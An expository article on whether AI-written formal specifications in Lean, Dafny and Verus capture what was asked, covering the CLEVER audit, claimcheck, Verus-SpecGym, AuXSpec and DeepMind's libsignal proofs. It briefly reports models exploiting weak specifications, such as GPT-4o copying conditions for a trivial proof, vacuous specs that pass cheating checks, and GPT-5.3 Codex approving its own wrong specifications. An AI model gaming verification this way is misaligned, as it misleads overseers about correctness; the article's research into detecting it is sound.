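The model has to replace `sorry` with a proof that any program satisfying one specification on all inputs also satisfies the other. Third, it writes the program, which is `x + y`. Fourth, it proves that this program satisfies the reference for all `x` and `y` by showing that `x + y - x - y` is 0. The fourth step uses the reference instead of the model's own specification, so a misreading in the first step can't make a wrong program look right. A model gets credit only if Lean accepts both proofs.

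In 2025 tests that allowed ten minutes per problem, no model completed more than one of CLEVER's 161 problems, and the only one completed was problem 53. Claude 3.7 with a proof-search tool proved 14 programs correct, but no setup proved more than three of its specifications equivalent to the reference specifications.

The reference for problem 53 uses subtraction so that a model can't copy it as its program. Thakur and colleagues wrote all their references in this indirect way, which sometimes made them inaccurate. Problem 72 is to write a function that returns true exactly when a list reads the same in both directions and its sum is at most `w`. The obvious specification, "the result is true if and only if both conditions hold", is correct, but they rejected it because GPT-4o copied the conditions into its program and got a trivial proof. Their replacement has four parts. If the result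 is true, the list is a palindrome. If the result is true, the sum is at most `w`. If the list isn't a palindrome, the result is false. If the sum is above `w`, the result is false. The last two parts are the contrapositives of the first two, and none of the four requires the result to be true. A program that always returns false therefore satisfies the reference, much as the empty list satisfied the first sorting specification.

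### Half of the references were wrong

The fault in problem 72 is one of many that an audit found in May 2026. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, ran three AI agents on the full benchmark: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights. The agents could compile their work and search Mathlib. They had an hour per attempt, or four hours for Kimi, which ran on slower hardware. An agent that failed to prove two specifications equivalent had to report that it had run out of ideas, that one specification contradicted the description, or that both were defensible readings of it. For either of the last two answers, it had to supply an argument or a counterexample.

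The audit found errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed each finding, accepted all of them and is correcting the benchmark. The verdicts came from Claude's runs, which the auditors inspected, but the other two agents, GPT-5.4 and Kimi, produced nearly the same list. Claude's list had 81 entries, including one problem with a faulty helper function, and the other two between them found the reference at fault in 77. All three models may have seen CLEVER in training, but a model that had memorised the references would probably have repeated their mistakes rather than found counterexamples to them.

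Four problems were impossible for other reasons. One requires proving the Collatz conjecture and another requires proving that there are infinitely many prime Fibonacci numbers, because otherwise nobody can show that the programs always finish.

The best agent now succeeded on 59 problems by CLEVER's own criterion, up from one. Newer models account for only part of the gain, since they also had better tools and more time. All 59 successes were on problems whose reference the audit considered sound. Claude succeeded on 151 of 157 feasible problems (96.2%) when its programs only had to satisfy its own specifications, provided those were valid readings of the description. Lean checked the proofs, but a Claude agent judged whether the specifications were valid, and the auditors looked over its reasoning. The 96.2% figure therefore depends on a judgment that Lean cannot check, while the count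 of 59 depends on references that were wrong half the time. Both problems are avoided by counting only feasible tasks with a sound reference, where GPT-5.4 wrote a program and proved it correct in 72 of 78 cases and Claude did so in 70. Claude's median proof attempt took under seven minutes and cost $1.17.

The agents also proved programs correct against wrong references, and Claude did so with valid proofs on 34 of the 81 flawed problems. This happened more often when the error made the specification too weak, because a weak specification is easy to satisfy. Trying to prove a program correct exposed only about half of the faulty references, while comparing each reference with a specification someone else had written from the same description exposed nearly all of them. Sosso and colleagues report that an earlier study, which tested the references on generated examples, had flagged only 18.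 The textbook advice to state a rule twice and prove the versions equivalent therefore works much better when someone else writes the second version.

### What went wrong in the references

Claude sorted the errors into twelve types. The auditors divided these types into those that come from the way Lean interprets a formula and those that would be errors in any language.

| Type of error | References | Example |
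|---|---|---|
| **Errors in expressing the rule in Lean** | **48** | |
| "And" where "if … then" was meant | 15 | Problem 152 requires two input lists to have equal length, which no program can ensure |
| Missing brackets | 12 | Problem 45 constrains a triangle's area only if its side is 0 |
| A demand that extends to invalid inputs | 7 | Problem 67 demands an answer for malformed text that has none |
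| Subtraction or division of natural numbers | 4 | Problem 153 counts every negative score as 0 |
| Reading past the end of a list or text | 4 | Problem 66 requires 0 to equal 65 for an empty text |
| Mismatched types of number | 3 | Problem 100 requires a list of negative length if the input is negative |
| An "or" that is always true | 3 | Problem 161 joins its cases with "or" instead of "and" |
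| A trivial claim that something exists | 2 | Problem 34 accepts an empty list |
| **Errors in the rule itself** | **34** | |
| Wrong meaning | 21 | Problem 89 describes decryption instead of encryption |
| Missing condition | 8 | Problem 138 allows zeros where the numbers must be positive |
| Missing special case | 4 | Problem 5 puts a separator after a single item |
| Excessive restriction | 2 | Problem 71 requires more accuracy than two decimals allow |

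Five references contain two types of error, so the twelve counts add up to 85 instead of 80. In two of those five, the errors belong to different groups, so 48 and 34 add up to 82.

The most common mistake is to join a precondition to the required result with "and" instead of making the result conditional on it. This is easy to do because, in English, "the lists have equal length and the result is their difference" sounds like a description of the normal case. In Lean, it requires both parts to be true for every input, which no program can satisfy because some inputs have unequal lengths. The correct specification is "if the lists have equal length, the result is their difference."

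Brackets matter because Lean groups "and" more tightly than "if … then". Suppose somebody writes `r ≥ 0 ∧ valid → r = total` to mean that the result `r` is never negative, and that it equals the total if the order is valid. Lean parses this as "if `r` is at least 0 and the order is valid, then `r` equals the total". A program that always returns −1 satisfies it, because the "if" part is then false.

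The errors in the specifications that Claude wrote were different. Almost all were errors of meaning, mostly missing conditions, and there were only ten in the first run and two after the auditors gave it written guidance. People who knew Lean well had written and reviewed the references, but a reviewer who knows what a formula is supposed to mean tends to read it that way and can easily overlook a missing pair of brackets.

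### When 80 minus 120 is zero

Since `Nat` has no negative numbers, subtraction on it needs a filler value, as Mathlib's zeta function does at 1. It returns 0 whenever the true answer would be negative, so 80 − 120 is 0. Suppose the shop with the refund agent writes its limit as "the payment minus the refund is at least zero":

```lean
structure LooseRefund (paid : Nat) where
  amount : Nat
  left   : paid - amount ≥ 0

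def tooMuch : LooseRefund 80 := ⟨120, Nat.zero_le _⟩
```

Lean accepts this refund of 120 on a payment of 80. The agent needs a proof of `80 - 120 ≥ 0`, which for natural numbers means 0 ≥ 0 because subtraction stops at zero. The library theorem `Nat.zero_le`, which states that every natural number is at least zero, proves the condition for any payment and any refund, so the condition rules nothing out. In school arithmetic, the condition is equivalent to `amount ≤ paid`, which does exclude 120. The proof uses no `sorry` and no suspicious axiom, so the safeguards against cheating provers would not catch it.

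The shop can fix this by avoiding subtraction and writing `amount ≤ paid`, or by calculating with integers and writing `(paid : Int) - amount ≥ 0`, which for a refund of 120 becomes the false statement −40 ≥ 0. The conversion has to come before the subtraction, because `((paid - amount : Nat) : Int)` subtracts first and then converts the resulting 0.

In CLEVER, problem 153 scores each name by its number of capital letters minus its number of small letters and asks for the name with the highest score. The reference computes the score as a natural number, so names that should score −1 and −5 both score 0, and the reference doesn't rank one above the other. Division on `Nat` discards the remainder, which causes a similar error in problem 139's reference about factorials. Problem 159 is also affected by truncated subtraction, although the audit lists it under missing conditions.

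Lean also supplies default values for missing elements of lists and texts. Problem 66 asks for the sum of the character codes of the capital letters in a text. The reference reads the first character without checking that there is one. If the text is empty, Lean supplies the default character, "A", whose code is 65. The sum for an empty text should be 0, so the reference requires 0 to equal 65.

Thakur and colleagues knew about this sort of loophole from an older benchmark, FVAPPS, which used a language model to write its specifications. One FVAPPS problem asks for the cheapest way to win an election by paying voters. The problem's first theorem requires the cost to be at least 0, but the cost is a natural number, so the theorem holds for every program. The other theorems set an upper bound and cover a few simple cases. A program that always returns 0 satisfies every theorem. Thakur and colleagues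 wrote CLEVER's reference specifications by hand to prevent this.

### Equivalence as a test

Requiring a proof of equivalence to a trusted reference can reject a good specification, even when the reference is sound. Problem 30 is to return the positive numbers in a list. The reference allows them in any order, while the agents' specifications required the original order. The description doesn't specify the order. Any program that keeps the original order satisfies both specifications, but one that reverses it satisfies only the reference, so the two aren't equivalent and the model fails. Problem 0 is to decide whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a given threshold. For lists too short to contain a pair, the reference permits either answer, while Claude's specification requires "false".

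The audit found 13 problems where the reference was sound but never matched the models' defensible readings. Most disagreements concerned unusual inputs that the description didn't mention. With more guidance, Claude wrote 157 valid specifications instead of 147, but the number equivalent to the reference fell from 59 to 56. The auditors then asked Claude to write out every admissible reading of the 105 problems it hadn't matched in the guided run. It produced 290 specifications, 15 of which matched the reference.

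Problem 32 asks for a root of a polynomial. The description mentions neither an approximation nor a tolerance, and every model-written specification required an exact root. But the benchmark requires the answer to be a fraction, and x³ + 2 has no root that is a fraction, so the literal reading cannot always be satisfied. The reference specification asks for an approximate root.

The test can also accept a bad specification. If a model repeats the reference's mistake, the two are equivalent, and this happened three times in the audit. A stranger case arises when no program can satisfy either specification:

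```lean
def SpecA (f : Nat → Nat) (x : Nat) : Prop := x ≠ 0 ∧ f x = x + 1
def SpecB (f : Nat → Nat) (x : Nat) : Prop := x ≠ 0 ∧ f x = 2 * x

theorem same (f : Nat → Nat) : (∀ x, SpecA f x) ↔ (∀ x, SpecB f x) :=
  ⟨fun h => ((h 0).1 rfl).elim, fun h => ((h 0).1 rfl).elim⟩
```

`SpecA` is meant to describe a program that adds one, and `SpecB` a program that doubles. Both make the most common mistake in the table: they require the input to be nonzero when they should only have left that case unspecified. Since 0 is an input, no program satisfies either specification on every input. Both sides of the `↔` are therefore false for every program, and two false statements are logically equivalent. The theorem has the same form as CLEVER's, and Claude proved two such equivalences in the audit, for problems 67 and 160.

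Sosso and colleagues suggest comparing the specifications input by input. This would separate `SpecA` from `SpecB`, because returning 3 for the input 2 satisfies `SpecA` but not `SpecB`. It wouldn't expose two identical specifications that are both unsatisfiable. Their other suggestion, requiring an example program that provably meets each specification, would expose them. CLEVER's final score already has some of this protection, because the fourth step requires a program that satisfies the reference. A vacuous equivalence can therefore raise a model's score for writing specifications but not its score for the whole task.

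### Testing a specification with examples

*VERINA* (2025), a second Lean benchmark from May 2025, relies less on proofs of equivalence. For each of its 189 tasks, it checks whether a model's specification rejects the outputs that a reference specification rejects, which it calls soundness, and accepts those that the reference accepts, which it calls completeness. An AI prover first tries to prove both properties, but it rarely settles the question, so the benchmark mostly falls back on examples of wrong and right outputs. A specification that differs from the reference only on empty lists can therefore pass unless one of the examples is an empty list. Testing on examples penalizes fewer defensible readings of a task, but it is weaker evidence that the specification matches the reference.

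Checking a specification against example outputs can miss a fault in the part that limits the inputs. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that accepted all the right outputs and rejected all the wrong ones, yet admitted none of the inputs that the program was supposed to handle. If no input meets the condition, the specification is vacuous and any program satisfies it. Nair and colleagues built the example deliberately, so it doesn't show how often models make this mistake. They recommend a separate score for the share of required inputs that a specification admits. They also count a failed search for an equivalence proof as inconclusive, whereas CLEVER counts it as a failure. In their trials with GPT-5.6 Sol on VERINA, between 85% and 96% of attempts, depending on the prompting method, produced a specification that passed Lean's type checker,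 which shows only that the formulas were well formed.

### Scores when the specification is given

Models improve much faster on tasks where they are given the specification, because a checker can then tell them whether they have succeeded. In September 2025, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues published more than 12,000 such tasks in *A benchmark for vericoding*. At least one of nine models solved 27% of the tasks in Lean, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust, and 82% in Dafny. Dafny's solver finds much of a proof by itself, and the models had probably learned Lean mostly from mathematics. On CLEVER's problems, the figure was 8.1%. In a sample of solved tasks, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from another language.

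These numbers are now out of date. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) reran 423 of the Lean tasks in May 2026. GPT-5.4 solved 24.6% of them when it had to answer without reasoning first, and 60.3% when it could reason, build on its earlier attempts and search Mathlib. Much of the difficulty had come from how researchers ran the test.

In some settings that spring, models were still much worse at writing proofs than programs. VeriContest, a set of 946 competition problems in Rust, appeared in the same month. According to *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), GPT-5.5 at first wrote correct code for 92% of the problems but completed the proof for only 14%. *P³* (2026) reported in August that Gemini 3 Pro solved 59% of VERINA tasks as an ordinary agent and 72% when it planned the program and the proof together.

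By October, four recent models running as ordinary coding agents had each solved all 189 VERINA tasks when given the specifications (Li, Shui and colleagues, 2026, *MAESTRO*). On AlgoVeri, a harder set of 77 classical algorithms, the same agents solved between 69 and 71. MAESTRO, a system in which one agent coordinates many others, raised this to 75 or 76.

One of the AlgoVeri tasks concerns push–relabel, a textbook algorithm for finding the largest flow through a network. Its specification treats a connection that appears twice in the input differently from the textbook definition. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 each began with the standard algorithm, which passed all the tests that another agent devised. Then parts of the proof failed, and an agent found a network on which the program violated the specification. Opus 5 rewrote the program and proved the new version correct. Li and colleagues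 present this as a proof catching a bug that tests had missed, but the standard algorithm was wrong only under the specification's unusual definition. If the departure from the textbook was unintended, the agent replaced a correct program with an incorrect one and supplied a valid proof that it met the specification.

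## Claimcheck and whether a specification says what was asked

CLEVER scored a model's specification against a reference that people had written by hand, and half of those references were wrong. Someone who asks an AI model for a program usually has no reference, only a few sentences of English. In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) present a tool that compares a formal specification directly with those sentences, and they measure how often it is right.

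### Two sets of input-output pairs

Suppose somebody asks for a program that removes duplicates from a list. Given 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, the program could keep one copy of each number and return 1, 2, 3, 4, or it could drop every number that occurs twice and return 1, 3, 4. Lahiri (2026) notes in *Intent Formalization* that a language model typically writes the first program, even if the person wanted the second.

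One way to describe the person's intent is as a set of pairs, each consisting of an input and an output that the person would accept for it. A specification also determines such a set. The intent gap is the difference between the two sets. From them, Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, define two properties. A specification is sound if the person would accept every pair that it accepts, and complete if it accepts every pair that the person would. In Lean:

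```lean
def Sound {α β : Type} (wanted spec : α → β → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ x y, spec x y → wanted x y

def Complete {α β : Type} (wanted spec : α → β → Prop) : Prop :=
  ∀ x y, wanted x y → spec x y
```

A faithful specification has both properties, so the two sets are equal. The sorting specification that asked only for ascending order is complete but unsound, because it accepts the empty list as an answer to every input. (Lahiri uses the two words the other way round.)

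Most program specifications have a precondition, which limits the inputs, and a postcondition, which limits the outputs. Either can be too strict or too loose. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a search program. It takes a sorted list and a number, and must return the number's first position in the list, counting from 0, or −1 if the number is absent.

| Fault | What the specification does | Case that exposes it | Consequence |
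|---|---|---|---|
| Precondition too strict | Requires each element to be larger than the last | The valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | A verified program may do anything on lists with repeats |
| Precondition too loose | Doesn't require the list to be sorted | The list 3, 2, 3 | A correct program may fail verification |
| Postcondition too strict | Doesn't allow −1 | A search for 24 in the first list | No program can satisfy it |
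| Postcondition too loose | Accepts any position that holds the number | Position 3 for the number 20, which first occurs at position 1 | A wrong program passes |

A specification can accept a wrong program if its postcondition is too loose or its precondition is too strict. Even a specification that is sound by the definition above can have the second problem, because its precondition can exclude inputs that the person cares about.

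Lean can check a proof of `Sound wanted spec` only after somebody has defined `wanted`, and that definition is itself a specification. If they define it as "keep one copy of each number" but meant the other reading, the proof can be valid and the program still wrong. Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) make the same point about English requirements in general in *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages*. A requirement has a set of intended pairs, but only the user knows what is in it, so no program can check that a formula matches it. Often the user doesn't know either until somebody asks about a specific case, such as the empty list.

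### Translating the specification back into English

Since proof is unavailable, a language model can be used to judge whether a specification matches a requirement. Amster and colleagues argue that giving the model both texts biases its answer. If the requirement is to sort a list, the model looks for sorting in the formula and may interpret it that way even when the formula specifies something else. Claimcheck therefore splits the work between two models. The first receives only the formal text and translates it into English. The second receives only this translation and the requirement, and judges whether they express the same guarantee.

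One of their examples is a Dafny program called `remove_front`, which should remove the first element of an array `a` and return the rest as `c`. Its contract is:

```dafny
requires a.Length > 0
ensures a[0..a.Length - 1] == c[..]
```

In Dafny, a slice includes its lower index but not its upper one, so `a[0..a.Length - 1]` leaves out the last element. For the array `[7, 8, 9]`, the contract requires `[7, 8]` instead of `[8, 9]`, and a program that removes the last element passes verification. The correct slice is `a[1..]`, which looks much the same to a reader who expects the contract to be right. The first model, which isn't told what the method is for, writes that `c` contains "all elements except the last one". The second model compares this with the request to remove the front element and reports a mismatch.

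### 3,234 labelled pairs

To test claimcheck, Amster and colleagues assembled 3,234 pairs, each consisting of a requirement and a formal text. The 1,296 Lean, 920 Isabelle and 656 Rocq pairs come from competition problems in PutnamBench, and the 362 Dafny pairs come from CloverBench, a collection of textbook programs. The researchers made the unfaithful pairs, in which the formal text doesn't match the requirement, by altering correct ones, for example by negating a theorem, changing a constant, or replacing "for all" with "there exists". Dafny's verifier accepts the program in all 182 unfaithful Dafny pairs.

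If every faithful text in a test set is an original and every unfaithful one has been edited, a judge can score well by noticing awkward edits without understanding the texts. Amster and colleagues therefore added 1,029 controls, edited texts that still mean the same. Some add a condition that is always true, and others insert a double negation or swap the sides of an "if and only if". In Lean and Dafny, each control has a machine-checked proof that its meaning did not change. For Isabelle and Rocq, the researchers argue once for each kind of edit that it preserves meaning.

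The evaluation compared claimcheck with two baselines, each a single call to a model that sees both texts. The second baseline also gets claimcheck's list of harmless rewrites and typical mismatches. The judge in all four rows below is Claude Sonnet 4.6, and claimcheck's translator is the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The score is the average of the percentage of faithful texts accepted and the percentage of unfaithful texts flagged, so guessing would give about 50.

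| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| Single call with the list | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| Claimcheck, judge also sees the formal text | 84.8 | 87.2 | 83.5 | 91.7 |
| Claimcheck | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |

About half of the gain over the plain single call comes from the list. The remaining 4.2 to 6.0 points come from the two-step method, mostly because it wrongly flags fewer faithful texts.

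The ablations support the explanation about bias. When the translator also saw the requirement, claimcheck flagged 6.0 to 8.8 points fewer of the unfaithful texts, while the share of faithful texts it accepted held steady or rose. This would happen if the translator described what the text was supposed to say. Showing the judge the formal text made it dispute more of the faithful texts. Removing some of the harmless rewrites from the list changed the score by less than a point, so the list wasn't simply revealing the answers about the controls.

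How much claimcheck helps depends heavily on the judge. Amster and colleagues repeated the test with three other models, using the version of claimcheck in which the judge also sees the formal text. On Lean, DeepSeek V4 Pro with its reasoning mode off scored 55.2 in a single call with the list, little better than guessing, and 82.2 with claimcheck. Gemini 3.7 Flash gained nothing from the translation, scoring 95.6 in a single call with the list and 95.2 with claimcheck. Its single call also beat claimcheck's best Lean score with Claude. Using the stronger judge therefore helps more than adding the second step. The fully separated version might still help Gemini a little, since with Claude it did better than the version tested here, but Gemini has few errors left to remove.

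### What the scores mean for 1,000 specifications

The Lean figures imply that claimcheck flags 88.4% of unfaithful statements and accepts about 87.4% of faithful ones. Suppose a company checks 1,000 specifications, of which 100 are unfaithful. Claimcheck would flag about 88 of the unfaithful specifications and 113 of the faithful ones. Someone would then have to review about 201 specifications, fewer than half of which are unfaithful. The roughly 799 accepted specifications would include about 12 unfaithful ones, or 1.5%, compared with 10% before the check.

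The single call with the list scores lower than claimcheck on Lean but misses fewer bad specifications. It flags 95.9% of them, but also flags about 265 good ones. A company building a medical device might accept the extra false alarms to miss fewer bad specifications, even though claimcheck has the higher average score.

False alarms matter more as models improve. If 10 of the 1,000 specifications were unfaithful, claimcheck would flag about 9 of them along with 125 good ones, so roughly one alarm in fifteen would be genuine. Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in *Beyond Compilation*, where AI judges graded models' Lean translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. For an agent built on GPT-5.2, human reviewers confirmed 54 of the judges' 67 rejections as real errors. For two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a second review by other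 AI models attributed only 4 of 54 rejections to errors in the translation. The newer models made fewer translation mistakes, but the GPT-5.2 judge still made grading mistakes.

### Planted errors and real ones

Planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make on their own. In the claimcheck test, 92% of the unfaithful statements in the Isabelle part and 83% in the Rocq part are negations of the correct statement, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defect to catch. Planted errors also don't come from misreading the requirement. A model that misreads a requirement writes a sensible specification of something else, and a judge with similar training may misread the requirement in the same way and miss the error.

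Translation into English can also hide an error. The loose refund rule `paid - amount ≥ 0` excludes nothing, because subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. A model could naturally translate it as "the payment minus the refund is at least zero", which is what the shop asked for. The translation reveals the error only if it explains how Lean's subtraction works. A translation can hide missing brackets in the same way, and the CLEVER audit found both kinds of mistake.

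Amster and colleagues cite only one direct comparison on real errors, and back-translation did worse in it. In the Mathesis project, people labelled Lean statements that models had written, and DeepSeek-V3 judged the same statements both directly and by back-translation. On a combined measure of precision and recall where 1 is perfect, direct judging scored 0.85 and back-translation scored 0.65. DeepSeek-V3 is an old model, but the result shows that gains on planted errors may not carry over to real ones.

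Models also tend to repeat the same real errors. Dai and colleagues asked Qwen3.6-Flash 30 times to specify a function that returns the last position where a list decreases, or −1 if it never does. Eight specifications shared one mistake, allowing −1 even when the list does decrease, and only five were correct, so a vote would have chosen the wrong one. Dai and colleagues instead have the model write the specification in two artificial languages with such different building blocks that it can't reuse the structure of one version in the other. They accept a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent.

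On HumanEval+, an extended version of the exercises behind CLEVER, this method accepted a specification for 30% of tasks and voting accepted one for 73%. The models' first drafts contained a correct specification for only 39% of tasks, so voting must have accepted many wrong ones. Even with the two languages, only 44% to 69% of the accepted specifications passed every test, depending on the model, so agreement between two versions is still weak evidence when the same model writes both.

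### Running the specification on test cases

A checker can also test the specification on concrete inputs and outputs, without relying on anyone's opinion about what it means. VERINA does this when it can't find a proof. Each row of the table about the search program is one such test.

Wrong outputs are harder to collect than right ones, and Verus-SpecGym takes many of them from Codeforces, a programming contest site. Contestants there can "hack" a rival's solution by submitting an input meant to break it. If the site rejects the input as invalid, a good precondition should reject it too. If the input is valid and the rival's program gives a wrong answer, a good postcondition should reject that answer. Real programmers made these mistakes, so they are more convincing than random changes. Agarwal and colleagues built 581 tasks this way for Verus, a verifier for Rust, averaging over 200 test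 cases each.

In the May 2026 results, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a specification that passed every test on 77.8% of the tasks, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 76.6% without the tests for invalid inputs and wrong outputs, because many of its specifications accepted everything they should but also accepted some of these. When asked to judge its own work, GPT-5.3 Codex approved 49 of 191 specifications that the tests had shown to be wrong.

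Tests are harder to run in Lean. A postcondition might state that no shorter route exists, and Lean can't check this by trying every route if there are infinitely many. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) pairs each postcondition with a second version that a computer can run. A proof that the two versions agree on all valid inputs means that every test of the second also counts as a test of the first. Lean could derive the second version automatically for about a third of the paper's 3,037 problems. For the rest, an AI model wrote it, and the proof of agreement had a median length of 112 lines.

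Because such tests take little compute, Wang and colleagues could use them as a reward in training. They trained an open model with 27 billion parameters, and counted a specification as acceptable if it passed the tests and AI judges approved it. The trained model wrote an acceptable specification on the first attempt for 65.7% of 300 test problems, up from 4.5% before training. Claude Opus 5, the best general model they tried, managed 57.7%. Two experts then checked 100 accepted specifications from the trained model and a smaller one, and confirmed 90. In the other ten, the precondition omitted a limit on the inputs, such as a guarantee that the answer fits in 32 bits. These errors are the safer kind, because the postconditions were right and a loose precondition only requires the program to handle more cases than necessary.

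A proof that the two versions agree doesn't guarantee that either matches what was asked. One author read through the 300 test problems and found nine where the proof had succeeded but the specification was wrong, because both versions contained the same misunderstanding. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that no finite set of tests can rule this out either. Someone who knows the right answers also has to write the tests. The contest site has already done this for its problems, but a company that wants a new payroll program has no existing tests to use.

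### Asking the person

Someone who can't read Lean may still be able to say whether a particular output is right. TiCoder, a system by Lahiri and colleagues, uses this ability. It has a model write several candidate programs, finds an input on which they disagree, and asks the user whether a proposed output is right. For a request to find the shared elements of two lists, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder discards every program that keeps repeats. According to *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), the user can also answer that the input shouldn't occur, which gives information about the precondition.

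Lahiri reports that in a study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder, compared with 40% without it. An earlier evaluation, *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), found that it took fewer than two questions on average to reach a test that matched the user's intent.

*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies the same idea to formal specifications, written in a logic about the order of events. Suppose a robot must make a delivery after every pickup, with no other pickup in between. The program compares two candidate formulas, finds that they differ on the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver", and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. Each answer eliminates at least one candidate and often many more. On 36 test formulas, the program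 always found the right one, usually with fewer than seven questions after ten initial examples, even when it began with millions of candidates. But the answers came from a simulated user that never made a mistake, and the program is guaranteed to find the right formula only if it is among the candidates.

That requirement is the main weakness of asking about examples. The questions cover only points where the candidates differ. If every candidate for the refund rule assumes that the shop and the bank use the same currency, no question about currency will come up.

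Open questions could in principle uncover such assumptions, but the results so far are mixed. In *Eliciting Specifications* (Allaham, Vempaty and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent asked up to ten questions about each of the 189 VERINA tasks before a model wrote the Lean specification. A simulated developer with access to the reference answered them. The best combination, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 asking the questions and GPT-5.6 writing the Lean, scored 65.6%, 6.3 points higher than without questions. When Sonnet 4.6 did both jobs, it scored lower than it had without questions. Having the answers wasn't enough, because the model still had to turn a longer English description into correct Lean.

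### Expert review

Experts can notice an omission that no test or candidate reveals, but they also overlook faults. Lahiri describes a Dafny specification for the shared-elements task that expert reviewers had labelled "strong". It required every element of the result to occur in both lists, but didn't require every shared element to occur in the result, so an empty list always satisfied it. Automated tests with altered outputs exposed the fault.

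Reading and proving complemented each other in the review of the AuXSpec problems. The 300 test problems contained 14 specification errors. The reviewer alone found nine, the attempted proofs alone found two, and both found the other three. One of the two errors found only by proof was a condition of the form `∀ i, i < n → A ↔ B`. Lean parses it as `(i < n → A) ↔ B`, so the specification rejected every output. The reviewer missed the error by reading the condition as its author meant it, but the proof attempt used Lean's parsing and showed that the two versions of the postcondition disagreed.

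Reviewers also disagree with each other. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of mathematically trained reviewers gave the same verdict in 76% to 91% of cases. In one case they disagreed about whether a Lean statement expresses a property that is already built into one of its types. An automatic checker can't be expected to agree with experts more often than they agree with each other. Part of its measured error rate comes from requirements that have more than one defensible reading.

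### Lahiri's case that this is the central problem

Lahiri, a researcher at Microsoft, argues that the intent gap will decide whether AI makes software more reliable or only produces more of it. Programmers used to catch misunderstandings by reading code, but AI models now write code faster than people can review it, and that code looks plausible even when it is wrong. Tests, solvers and proof assistants could take over much of the checking, but they need a specification to check against, and only the user can say whether that specification is right. The user's attention is therefore the main constraint, so Lahiri wants tools that get as much information as possible from each question they put to the user.

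This doesn't always require a complete specification. Lahiri describes a range that starts with a few tests where a request is ambiguous. Next come contracts that a program checks as it runs, then full specifications with proofs. At the far end are small special-purpose languages in which the specification is complete enough to generate the program. A system called 3DGen used this last approach to produce verified parsers for 20 network data formats from their published English descriptions.

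The recent proof-writing results on VERINA support part of the argument, since finding proofs is now less of an obstacle than it was. But in Verus-SpecGym, Agarwal and colleagues found that GPT-5.3 Codex could write a program that passed the tests for 153 of 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification. So when a program and its specification disagree, the specification may well be the one at fault. A formal specification then helps mainly by exposing a disagreement that somebody has to settle, and a developer who automatically changes the program to match the specification could make the program worse.

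The AuXSpec results suggest that better models will probably write fewer specifications that misstate a clear requirement, but even they can't tell from the words "remove duplicates" alone which of the two lists a person wants. Most of the evidence also comes from short, self-contained functions. Lahiri points out that most programming means changing existing software, where a request such as "add caching" also means that the rest of the program should behave as before. Very often nobody has written down how it behaves now.

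## Signal and AI-written proofs about deployed code

Signal's encryption code is in daily use, whereas the benchmark programs described so far are mostly exercises. On November 10, 2026, Google DeepMind announced that AI agents had taken four weeks to prove security properties of libsignal, the library that encrypts Signal messages. *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo et al., 2026) reports that the system of the same name wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. The proofs cover both the design of the protocol and the compiled machine code.

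### What Signal's encryption has to guarantee

Before two phones can exchange encrypted messages, they have to agree on a secret over a network that an attacker may control. Signal does this with a handshake called PQXDH, which combines elliptic-curve cryptography with a newer method designed to resist quantum computers. The recipient can be offline, because her phone has already uploaded the necessary public keys to a server. The Triple Ratchet then keeps changing the keys. One part applies a one-way function to each key to get the next, and the phone then deletes the old key. In the second part, the phones send each other fresh key material as they take turns replying. The third adds protection against quantum computers.

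Chaudhuri and colleagues list four properties that their proofs establish. Handshake secrecy means that an attacker who watches the handshake does not learn the secret. Authentication means that a message accepted as coming from a contact was sent with that contact's keys. Forward secrecy means that a thief who copies the keys from a phone today can't read yesterday's messages. Post-compromise security means that new messages are safe again once the thief has lost access and the phones have exchanged fresh key material.

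A toy version of forward secrecy shows how such a property becomes a type. It is far simpler than anything in the real proofs.

```lean
inductive Msg where
  | text                -- the secret message
  | key  (n : Nat)
  | next (k : Msg)      -- the key that follows k
  | enc  (k m : Msg)    -- m encrypted with k

inductive Knows (seen : Msg → Prop) : Msg → Prop where
  | saw  {m}   : seen m → Knows seen m
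  | step {k}   : Knows seen k → Knows seen (.next k)
  | dec  {k m} : Knows seen (.enc k m) → Knows seen k → Knows seen m
```

`Knows seen m` is the proposition that an attacker who has seen certain things can work out `m`. The attacker can use what they saw, compute the next key from a key they have, or decrypt a message if they have its key. Each proof of `Knows seen .text` is therefore a recipe for reading the secret message. Here is one:

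```lean
theorem attack :
    Knows (fun m => m = .enc (.key 0) .text ∨ m = .key 0) .text :=
  .dec (.saw (Or.inl rfl)) (.saw (Or.inr rfl))
```

The attacker has recorded the encrypted message and stolen key 0, and the proof consists of decrypting the message with that key. If the phone had deleted key 0 before the theft and kept only `.next (.key 0)`, there would be no attack, because none of the three rules leads from a key back to the one before it. A short induction proves this in Lean.

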